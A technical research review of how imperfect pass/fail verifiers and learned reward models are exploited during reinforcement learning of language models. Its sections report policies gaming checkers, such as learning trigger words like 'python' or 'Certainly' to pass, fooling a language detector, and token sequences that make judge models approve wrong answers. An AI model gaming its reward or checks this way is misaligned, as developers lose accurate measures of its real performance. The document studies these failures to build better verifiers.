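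$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \left[p \ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}\right] + p\,D_{\text{inside}} + (1-p)\,D_{\text{outside}}$$

The bracket is the cost of moving probability between the two groups. $D_{\text{inside}}$ and $D_{\text{outside}}$ measure how much the mix changes within each group, and neither can be negative. So any policy within the budget satisfies

$$p \ln\frac{p}{\varepsilon} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon} \le K$$

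A policy reaches this limit if it makes every blind-spot output more likely by one common factor and every other output less likely by another. Solving for $p$ gives the highest possible share of blind-spot outputs:

| KL budget $K$ | $\varepsilon$ = 1 in 100 | $\varepsilon$ = 1 in 10,000 | $\varepsilon$ = 1 in a million | $\varepsilon$ = 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 8% | 2.3% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
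| 1 nat | 36% | 16% | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| 3 nats | 77% | 40% | 26% | 19% |
| 10 nats | 100% | 100% | 76% | 58% |

Rarity gives little protection when only divergence is limited. At a limit of 1 nat, making the blind spot a million times rarer lowers the maximum share of outputs that can fall in it only from 36% to 6.8%, because the divergence needed to reach a given rate grows with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$. Best-of-60,000 sampling is more constrained than an arbitrary policy with the same divergence of about 10 nats. It can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million output to 5.8% at most, compared with 76% for the arbitrary policy.

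A drift of 10 nats over a whole answer can be small at each token, because the answer's divergence is the sum of the divergences at each token. Over 500 tokens, 10 nats averages 0.02 nats per token, about the divergence from shifting the probabilities of two words from 50–50 to 60–40.

The same formula tightens Moya and colleagues' earlier general bound, which let accepted bad outputs gain up to 22 percentage points in the running example at $\beta = 1$. Those outputs start at 1 in 1,000 and the divergence can't exceed 0.099 nats, so their share can reach only about 3.7%. By the same formula, the gated optimum with 55% bad outputs in that example is at least 3.1 nats from the reference policy, so a budget of 3 nats would have ruled it out.

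A divergence budget usually applies to the average over prompts, so the policy can move far on a few prompts while the average stays small. An average of 0.1 nats permits 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred if the policy doesn't move on the others. On those prompts, the probability of an output in a one-in-a-million blind spot could rise to 76%.

### Capping the growth of every output

A KL budget limits only the average movement, so a single rare output can still become a million times as likely. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, proposed an agent called a *quantilizer*, which limits how much more likely any output can become. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, presents quantilizers as an alternative to agents that maximize expected utility. Those agents can choose harmful plans when the utility function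 leaves out something the operators care about.

A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's outputs by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to their reference probabilities. Each output in that top fraction becomes $1/q$ times as likely, and the rest drop to zero. The blind spot's probability therefore satisfies

$$p \le \frac{\varepsilon}{q}$$

This bound holds however wrong the score is. With $q = 1\%$, the probability of landing in a one-in-a-million blind spot can rise to at most 1 in 10,000. The quantilizer's KL divergence is then $\ln(1/q)$, or 4.6 nats, but an arbitrary policy with the same divergence could produce blind-spot outputs 38% of the time.

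The cap applies to good outputs too. If the reference policy solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a quantilizer with $q = 1\%$ solves it at most 1% of the time. To teach the model something it can barely do, a developer has to allow a larger increase than that, and outputs in the blind spot can then become more common by up to the same factor.

Filtering with a bare gate is a form of quantilization in which $q$ is the pass rate. In the running example, filtering makes each passing output, good or bad, only 1.11 times as likely. On a hard prompt where one output in 1,000 passes, it makes each passing output 1,000 times as likely.

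### When a few outputs have enormous rewards

In the cases so far, a policy had to produce outputs in the blind spot with substantial probability to do damage. With an unbounded reward, it can score very well by producing an extreme output only occasionally. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, start from the KL divergence needed to raise an output's probability from $\varepsilon$ under the reference policy to a small $\alpha$, which is about $\alpha \ln(\alpha/\varepsilon)$ nats. They then ask how much that divergence can increase the reward when the error in the reward is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

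Suppose the chance of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$ under the reference policy. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces them 1% of the time gains at least 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of about 0.15 nats. A policy that produces rewards above a million once in 100,000 outputs also gains at least 10 points, but its KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy-tailed error, some policies get arbitrarily high average reward at arbitrarily small KL divergence while being no more useful than the reference policy.

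With light tails, a bounded KL divergence allows only a bounded gain in reward. If the error is also independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty enough can raise the optimal policy's true quality to any level. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence probably fails in practice. They also note that the bad low-divergence policies are only some of the policies that score well, so the theorem doesn't imply that training will find one.

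A gate's own reward can't cause this failure because it never exceeds 1. To gain half a point on average, the policy has to pass 50 percentage points more often. A second reward with no upper limit could still cause the failure if the gate misses the extreme outputs. Clipping the second reward would prevent this but can also remove real information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that no longer accounts for huge losses.

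They also tested two openly available reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They then ran an automated search for token sequences that one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, would rate highly. The best sequence found was so unnatural that the reference model gave it a probability of about $e^{-1340}$. Writing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A KL budget therefore protects well against gibberish that fools a scorer, but much less well against a fluent answer that the reference policy would write once in a million attempts. The search wasn't exhaustive and may have missed high-scoring sequences that require less KL divergence.

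### Resampling until something passes

People often use a bare gate by sampling until an output passes. This gives the same mix of good and bad outputs as filtering, so on any one prompt, a pass is equally likely to be bad whether it comes on the first attempt or the thousandth.

Across many prompts, the bad share rises with the number of attempts because the later passes come mostly from hard prompts, which is also why Li and colleagues' pooled share rises in training. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the rise over repeated attempts on MBPP and a similar set of Python tasks, HumanEval. The gate was each task's original tests, and the audit was a much larger test suite. They used at least 200 programs per task and model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

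An appendix gives a simple model of the effect, with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Of the tasks, 58% are easy, and the model solves them on 87% of attempts. The other 42% are hard, and it solves them on 13% of attempts. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. For 1,000 tasks, these values imply:

| Attempt | Good programs passed | Bad programs passed | Bad share at this attempt | Bad share so far |
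|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 559 | 110 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 85 | 61 | 42% | 21% |
| 3 | 28 | 39 | 58% | 24% |
| No limit | 716 in total | 284 in total | approaches 63% | 28% |

Whether another attempt is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad program does. If a bad program does as much harm as a good one does good, the second attempt is worthwhile (85 against 61) but the third isn't. If it does four times as much harm, only the first attempt is worthwhile.

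Stroebl and colleagues also directly measured the best limit on the number of attempts. They shuffled each task's 200 programs 1,000 times, scored a good result as 1 and subtracted a fixed penalty for a bad one. At a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even with no penalty for computing time. At a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero. The share of bad results climbed steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

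A larger share of weaker models' passing programs were bad, and several of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made. Poor tests on some tasks caused much of this. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of passing programs were bad. Some of the MBPP cases may be audit errors, since Zhang confirmed real bugs in only about half of similar disagreements. Stroebl and colleagues had removed 28 MBPP tasks on which every passing program failed the larger suite, but this filter wouldn't catch every faulty test.

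A similar problem occurs in mathematics when the goal is valid reasoning but the check covers only the final answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read solutions step by step and found correct answers with flawed reasoning across the models and benchmarks they tried. Drawing more samples, or searching step by step with a reward model, didn't significantly reduce the problem. These false positives most distorted the share of problems with at least one correct final answer among $N$ samples, which counts a problem as solved even if every correct answer rests on flawed reasoning.

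### Measurements with learned rewards

Long before these studies of gates, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true reward changes with drift when the trained reward is a graded score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

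The gold score first rose and then fell, while the score being optimized kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a' - b'\ln d)$$

The constants depend on the reward model, and larger reward models gave better results. Under the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at $d = a/2b$ and falls to zero at twice that $d$, which is four times the divergence. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed it at $n = 60{,}000$, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after all the data were in.

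Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or decline, so a safe KL limit for one method doesn't apply to the other. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence. It acted like stopping the run early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

They found no clean law for the amount of data used to train the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the developer has $M$ pairwise comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the gain in true reward is at most

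$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2\rho M)\}}$$

where $\rho$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The data term comes from a simple argument. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, so the data can't support anything better than picking the best of those, and the best of $N$ normal draws lies roughly $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above the mean. The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats.

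To test the data term, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained much smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each small model, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. In the main experiment, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance in that peak and $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, too close to tell which fits better. $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fit better in tests with larger reward models and noiseless labels. The experiments used no human preferences, and they only selected and reweighted the reference policy's answers, without training the policy.

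Both scaling laws describe average quality, which can hide rare failures that the check misses. If one answer in 200 is a serious violation and the rest have improved, the average gold score may still be rising. A developer can use the laws to help decide how far to trust a graded reward, but not to determine how many nats of drift are safe for a pass/fail gate.

### Whether training reaches the ceiling

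The ceilings for best-of-n and KL budgets describe the worst policy within a limit, which training may not find. Training can reward only the outputs a policy samples. If a blind-spot output has a one-in-a-million chance of being sampled, it appears in about one of every 125,000 groups of eight. Before it is first sampled, updates from other prompts could make it less likely, or more likely, as in the leakage that Moya and colleagues describe.

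Most drift may also be unrelated to the blind spot. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy increase its KL divergence without affecting either the trained reward or the true one, while a small, targeted change can alter behavior a lot. A model that has drifted 10 nats may have changed only its tone and the length of its answers, and still write the blind-spot output once in a million attempts.

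## Why does a low measured error rate fail to predict what training will meet?

Before training, a developer usually measures the gate's false-accept rate on a labeled set of outputs, but the policy will write different ones. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability that a policy writes output $y$, the rate for that policy is

$$\text{false-accept rate}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_{y\ \text{bad}} \pi(y)\,[\,y \text{ passes}\,]}{\sum_{y\ \text{bad}} \pi(y)}$$

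The bracket depends on the gate and the weights on the policy. A test set fixes the weights once, but training changes them at every step, generally shifting them toward outputs that pass.

The false-accept rate can rise even when training does no harm. In the running example, 900 good outputs pass, and so does 1 of the 100 bad ones. If training only filters out failing outputs, the policy ends up writing those 901 outputs in the same proportions. Every bad output it still writes passes, so the false-accept rate has risen from 1% to 100%, while the bad share among passes is still 0.11%. A rising false-accept rate therefore shows that the old measurement no longer applies, but a developer needs the bad share or the true reward to measure the damage.

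### Random errors and the factor J

The measured rate does carry over to training when errors are random, because every bad output is then equally likely to pass and the policy can't learn to exploit the errors.

Let $a$ be the false-accept rate and $b$ the false-reject rate. A good output earns $1-b$ on average and a bad one earns $a$. The difference is

$$J = 1 - a - b$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. The group-relative advantage subtracts the group's mean reward, so only this difference matters, and random errors shrink the contrast between good and bad outputs by the factor $J$. If both error rates are 20%, $J$ is 0.6 and training still favors correct answers, only less strongly. At $J = 0$ the reward carries no information, and below zero it favors wrong answers. (Dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor.)

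Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this implies for a whole training run. They treat a prompt as a choice among a fixed set of answers and follow the total probability $w$ of the wrong ones. In the simplest case, with one good and one bad answer and no KL term, GRPO gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(w)}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(w)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ alone decides whether wrong answers die out or take over. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change the rate of learning but not its fate, and they estimate that training at $J = 0.5$ needs about twice as many steps.

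Their equation implies that gate errors weaken the training signal more near the end of training. With a perfect gate, $\sigma$ shrinks as wrong answers disappear, which amplifies the remaining signal. Random false rejects keep $\sigma$ from shrinking. When both error rates are 20% and 1% of answers are still wrong, the signal is about 15% as strong as with a perfect gate, compared with the 60% implied by $J$.

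### How much random error training tolerates

Experiments with random errors mostly find small losses. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the language model Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems and deliberately corrupted the test results. In their main experiment, each prompt had a fixed chance of having all the test results for its group of answers inverted. At the rates they tried up to 20%, the average reward on validation problems stayed within 1 point of the clean run's 89.0. At 30% it was 2 points lower, and from 40% it dropped substantially. The uncertainty is larger than these small gaps, since at 20% the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

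Inverting the pass/fail results of a whole group of answers does less harm than inverting the results of single answers. Whole-group inversion exactly reverses the ranking of the answers, so if it happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $1-2p$ times the clean one. Inverting single results misranks those answers relative to the rest of the group. At a 10% rate, single-answer inversion lowered the best validation reward from 90.0 to 86.4, while whole-group inversion lowered it only to 89.1. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs per setting.

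The same pair of error rates can produce different training signals. Suppose the gate fails 20% of good answers and passes 20% of bad ones. If the errors always invert the whole group, the advantages are right 80% of the time and reversed 20% of the time. If errors on good answers and errors on bad answers instead occur independently, each affecting all such answers in a group, the advantages are right 64% of the time, reversed 4% of the time, and zero otherwise because every answer gets the same reward. In both cases, the average signal is 0.6 times what it would be without errors.

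Gupta and Joshi report a more extreme case from Lv and colleagues' *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025). With rewards inverted on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a set of mathematics problems still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards inverted on 30% of questions, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

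Slower learning also lowers final performance when the training budget runs out. In Rad and colleagues' coding experiments, as Gupta and Joshi summarize them, models trained at $J = 0.3$ scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8 for models trained with clean tests. With a KL penalty, more training may not help, because the theory predicts that the policy settles at a mix that depends on $J$.

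The bigger limitation is how these experiments create errors. Plesner and colleagues redraw the errors each time the model is given a prompt, so no wrong answer passes reliably. They state that their controlled runs don't model persistent blind spots. The same caution applies to a simulated cheating monitor with random errors.

### A high J can hide a blind spot

$J$ averages over all bad outputs, but blind-spot outputs compete with correct ones separately from other bad outputs. In the running example, the overall $J$ is 0.99, but it is 0 if we count only blind-spot outputs as bad, because they always pass, as correct outputs do.

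False rejects make this comparison worse. Suppose the gate also rejects 10% of correct outputs at random. The overall $J$ is still high, at 0.89. But a correct output now receives an average reward of 0.9 and a blind-spot output receives 1, so $J$ for that comparison is −0.1, and the policy maximizes reward by producing blind-spot outputs. The effect is the same as adding a second reward that is 0.1 higher for bad outputs than for good ones. At $\beta = 0.01$, the earlier formula gives a bad share among passes of 96% at the optimum, up from 0.11%. False rejects that would only slow training under an otherwise sound gate can therefore make the policy favor a rare blind spot.

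If the gate passed blind-spot outputs only half the time and always passed correct ones, $J$ for the comparison would be +0.5 and training would favor correct answers. So the danger depends on how reliably the gate makes the mistake as well as on how often the mistake comes up in a test set.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues tested systematic errors by planting them in an otherwise perfect checker. The task was arithmetic with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because the exact answers were known, they could track the true reward and both error rates throughout training. At each of 500 steps, the policy wrote four answers to each of 64 questions. The two main models answered about 20% of questions correctly at the start.

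The planted errors led to three outcomes. In a *delay*, true reward rises more slowly but ends near the clean run's level. In a *plateau*, it rises and then stalls well below that level. In a *collapse*, it falls, sometimes to almost zero. The table shows the percentage of new questions answered correctly after training.

| Planted error | Outcome | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | clean run | 85.6 | 93.5 |
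| Passes 50% of wrong answers at random | delay | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | delay | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | delay | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Passes answers within 10% of the true value | plateau | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | plateau | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes anything containing "python" | collapse | 0.6 | 2.0 |

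OLMo with random false rejects finished 13.5 points below the clean run, so "delay" understates the harm in that case. Still, passing half of all wrong answers at random did far less damage than passing those that contained a particular word.

With the gate that passed near misses, the false-accept rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50. Nearly every answer then earned the reward, so rewards within a group rarely differed and the policy had almost nothing to learn from. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range, so that the gate passed near misses only above the true value, or only below it. This gate accepts strictly fewer wrong answers and starts with a lower false-accept rate, so a developer comparing measured error rates would have chosen it. Yet training with it ended worse, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that errors on one side push the policy to overestimate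 or underestimate consistently.

### Why one trigger word is worse than another

The damage came from other changes in the answers that accompanied the trigger word. When the word was "python", the policy wrote code that nobody ran and then gave an arbitrary number as the result. With "Certainly", it opened with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with a trigger's *conditional advantage*. They take all outputs $S_t$ that contain the trigger $t$ and average the advantages $A^*$ that a perfect checker would have given them:

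$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

It is positive if outputs with the trigger tend to be better than others for the same question, and negative if they tend to be worse. They then trained about 60 models, each against a gate that passed any output containing one particular three-word phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
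|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases that appeared with good answers led to plateaus, whether common or rare, because the policy learned them along with correct arithmetic. Among phrases that appeared with bad answers, common ones caused collapse and rare ones faded. The model trained on "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions without answering.

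The phrase "let me verify" became less common even though the gate rewarded every output that contained it. Those outputs never had a negative advantage, so only updates that favored other outputs can have made the phrase rarer. This looks like what Moya and colleagues call negative leakage.

Egashira and colleagues tested only "rare" phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of outputs, because each phrase required a training run. Their results don't show what happens to a trigger that starts in one output in a thousand, although they suggest that whether it correlates with correct work would matter.

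The starting model matters too. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training. The false-accept rate stayed at zero and the run looked clean, although the same gate had ruined two other models. But a gate that passed near misses was worse for the instruction-tuned model. Training collapsed at every tolerance tested except the tightest, 0.01%.

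Making the trigger unreliable also helped. When "python" made a wrong answer pass only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting the word and did almost as well as in the clean run. This is roughly what we would expect from comparing correct answers with the blind spot, since only correct answers always passed.

The starting error rate can also be too pessimistic. One gate rejected every answer written in English, so its false-reject rate began near 1 and its $J$ near 0. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

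Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty gate with the perfect checker on some steps. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten was enough to turn the plateaus into something like delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger and the false-accept rate still reached 1. The policy had learned to combine the trigger with correct work, so the faulty gate passed everything and the training signal came from the perfect checker.

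The outcomes were stable across three random seeds, and a 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern in a shorter run. However, the errors were artificial and each gate usually had only one, while a real judge or test suite may have many that interact.

### The same error rate, spread differently over prompts

The word triggers worked on every question, but many real errors affect only some tasks, as when a test suite misses a bug in one task. Li and colleagues held the error rate fixed and varied how widely an error applies.

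Li and colleagues trained a policy, a tiny network with 101,706 parameters, on 64 single-digit multiplications. It could answer with any two-digit string, so each prompt had one correct answer and 99 wrong ones. For each prompt, the gate accepted the correct answer and one wrong one, so its false-accept rate was always 1 in 99, counting every wrong string equally. They changed only how many prompts shared the same accepted wrong answer, from one to all 64.

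Before training, 12.8% of the answers that passed were wrong, averaged over prompts. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one prompt, training cut this share to 2.5% and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 prompts accepted the same wrong answer, the wrong share of passing answers ended at 16.0% and accuracy at 84.0%. The 16.0% averages ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, five of which ended below the starting level.

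A short calculation explains why sharing matters. Let $V$ be the policy's pass rate, assumed equal on all prompts. Where the gate accepts the wrong answer, its advantage (without dividing by the standard deviation) is $1 - V$, and where the gate rejects it, $-V$. If a fraction $u$ of the policy's uses of that answer fall on prompts that accept it, the average push is

$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

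So the answer grows when $u$ is above the pass rate and shrinks when it is below. For example, an answer with $u = 0.6$ grows at a pass rate of 50% but shrinks once the pass rate reaches 70%. The formula assumes that all prompts influence one another equally, and Li and colleagues found other influences in their network about as large, so it indicates a tendency rather than a reliable threshold.

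To check that shared parameters were responsible, the researchers gave each prompt its own copy of the network. The number of prompts sharing the wrong answer then made almost no difference.

Whether the bad share rises or falls overall depends on the size of the training steps. At three times the learning rate, the bad share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 points, when the same wrong answer was accepted on every prompt. At still larger rates, even wrong answers that were each accepted on only one prompt became more common. The effect of sharing was more consistent. When the same wrong answer was accepted on more prompts, the final bad share was higher in 10 of the 11 combinations of algorithm and learning rate, and training diverged in the other one.

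Li and colleagues gave the gate two errors per prompt, one wrong answer accepted on every prompt and one accepted only on that prompt, then compared removing the universal answer with removing all 64 individual ones. Each repair eliminates 64 pairs of a prompt and an accepted wrong answer, so an audit that counts errors would rate them equally. At the smaller learning rate, removing the universal answer led to 98.7% accuracy and removing the individual ones led to 90.9%. At the larger rate, the gap was 38 points, with a 95% interval from 22 to 55. The trained reward was at least 97.3% in every case, so it did not reveal the lower accuracy.

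We can't estimate the size of the effect in a language model from a network this small, with wrong answers planted in its early training. Nobody has yet measured $u$ for a real model and gate. The result is still a reason to fix an error that works on many tasks before fixing unrelated errors that together cover as many tasks.

### Training doesn't count every false accept equally

An error rate weights every output equally, but GRPO gives a passing answer more weight when fewer answers in its group pass. If the policy writes 16 answers to a prompt and only one passes, the earlier formula gives that answer an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, or 3.87. If 15 of the 16 pass, each passing answer has an advantage of $1/\sqrt{15}$, or 0.26. A false accept that is the only pass in its group therefore gets 15 times the weight of one that passes alongside 14 others. Without the division by the standard deviation,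 the advantages are 15/16 and 1/16, so the ratio is still 15.

Suppose a batch contains 100 false accepts, of which 10 are the only pass in their group and 90 are in groups where 15 answers passed. The 10 contribute about 62% of the total weight on false accepts. A test set that records only how many bad outputs passed would not show this difference in weight.

The heavily weighted passes are also the most likely to be wrong. If the policy solves a hard problem once in 1,000 tries and the gate passes 1% of wrong answers, about 91% of the passes on that problem are false. So when only one answer in a group passes, the update usually pushes the policy hard toward a wrong answer. If the wrong answers share a trick, these updates all reinforce it, but if each is a different mistake, the policy may learn little from them.

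### What the wider literature adds

Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies finds the same division across many setups. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors a policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. It also identifies an intermediate case, in which errors are systematic but tied to particular prompts in ways the policy can't exploit. Zhang's weak test suites, for example, inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on new problems essentially unchanged, and the false accepts didn't grow over 800 steps. In another study, replacing correct reference answers with the model's own wrong ones lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

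A checker that is more accurate on a fixed test set doesn't reliably produce a better trained policy. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that classified answers far more accurately than a standard rule-based one but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

They also report evidence that a gate's accuracy depends on who writes the answers. One verifier, which judged answers without seeing the correct one, accepted 32% of wrong answers from weak models and 83% from strong ones, presumably because stronger models make more plausible mistakes. It also rejected 49% of correct answers on hard problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest. On those hard problems, a wrong answer that it reliably accepted would pass about twice as often as a correct one.

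However, that comparison used different models and no training. A policy under training might change in other ways, and Gupta and Joshi acknowledge that nobody has directly measured in reinforcement learning how far audits on fixed outputs understate exploitable false accepts. Egashira and colleagues did track the rate during training, but for errors they had planted. The closest case with natural errors is a policy graded by its own majority vote. In one such run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in roughly 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Because this grader changes with the policy, it may well degrade faster than a fixed one.

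The studies also use a narrow range of models. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and Llama models have sometimes behaved quite differently, as in Lv and colleagues' experiment. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, along with an independent measure of true reward.

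## What do adversarial examples teach about gates, and where does the comparison fail?

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. A classifier can label nearly every photo in a test set correctly and still mislabel a slightly altered version of almost every one. Researchers have known since 2013 that an image classifier's low error rate on test data is a poor guide to the errors a deliberate search can find.

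Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such errors by keeping a network's parameters fixed and adjusting an image to increase the network's error, whereas training adjusts the parameters to reduce it. A barely visible change was enough to make the network misclassify the image. A second network trained on different data also misclassified some of the same altered images, so the errors weren't specific to one training run.

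Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave a much faster method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The gradient of the network's error $L$ shows, for each pixel, whether brightening it would make the error larger or smaller. The *fast gradient sign method* shifts every pixel by the same small amount $\eta$ in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \eta\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x)\right)$$

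A network that read handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the images altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

They explained this by arguing that networks behave too much like linear functions. In a linear function of $n$ inputs with weights of equal size, random changes of size $\eta$ mostly cancel, but changes that all push the output the same way add up to an effect about $\sqrt{n}$ times as large. For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, which contains 150,528 numbers, that factor is about 388. The attack works whether or not this explanation is right, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes it. That paper reports that an image and its adversarial version usually fall in different linear pieces of the network, and that the network is less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one.

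*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes a single small change that makes a classifier mislabel most natural images, and that often works on other networks too. This resembles a blind spot in a gate that covers many prompts, so it is a closer comparison than a change that fools a classifier on one image but is of little use on others.

### How a small error set can be close to everything

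High-dimensional geometry gives a more general reason to expect errors near ordinary inputs. Suppose an input consists of $d$ independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, and the classifier errs on a set of inputs with total probability $\varepsilon$. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a standard result in probability, then implies

$$\Pr(\text{distance to the nearest error} \le r) \;\ge\; \Phi\left(r - \Phi^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)\right)$$

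where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The bound holds for an error set of any shape, and $d$ doesn't appear in it. But the distance between two typical inputs does grow with $d$. It is about $\sqrt{2d}$, or 549 for the 150,528 numbers in the image above.

| Error rate | Half of all inputs have an error within | 99% of inputs have an error within |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
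| 1 in 10,000 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| 1 in a million | 4.8 | 7.1 |

So with an error rate of 1%, half of all inputs are less than 1/200 as far from an error as from another typical input. Making errors 10,000 times rarer only doubles this limit. A KL budget follows the same logarithmic pattern.

The numbers in a real image aren't independent draws from a normal distribution. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves related bounds for data that a generator function produces from random inputs. Under that model, two classifiers that are both almost always right must share some adversarial perturbations. A second gate with a similarly low error rate may therefore miss some of what the first misses.

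Text is made of discrete tokens (words or parts of words), but a similar bound holds. Suppose a gate errs on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all strings of $n$ independent tokens. Then the average string is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}}$$

token changes away from an error. For 500 tokens, this is 34 changes at an error rate of 1% and 59 at one in a million. In real text the tokens depend heavily on each other, so these numbers only illustrate the effect. The bound also doesn't help anyone find the nearest error, which may be gibberish that no language model would write.

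### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

The obvious defense is *adversarial training*, which means finding inputs the classifier gets wrong and adding them, correctly labeled, to its training data. Goodfellow and colleagues did this by making new adversarial images from the current version of the network at each step. According to *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017), the error rate on such images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

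That figure measures resistance to one way of making adversarial images. Researchers who evaluated defenses learned to distrust such figures, because defenses that did well against a fixed set of attacks often did much worse against an *adaptive* attack, one designed with knowledge of the defense. A defense can also make an attack fail without removing any errors. For example, if it makes the gradient uninformative, an attack that follows the gradient fails, but a different search may still succeed.

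Recent work suggests that the lesson still holds for judge models, although fine-tuning a judge on known attacks can help during training. Li, Wu and Liu's *AdvJudge-Zero* (2026), as summarized by Gupta and Joshi, searched for short token sequences that make a judge approve wrong answers. Fine-tuning the judge on the sequences it found cut the average number of false accepts in a reinforcement learning run from 655 to 42, over ten runs. It also prevented all eight collapses that false accepts had caused across two datasets. But new sequences from a fresh search against the fine-tuned judges still passed between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

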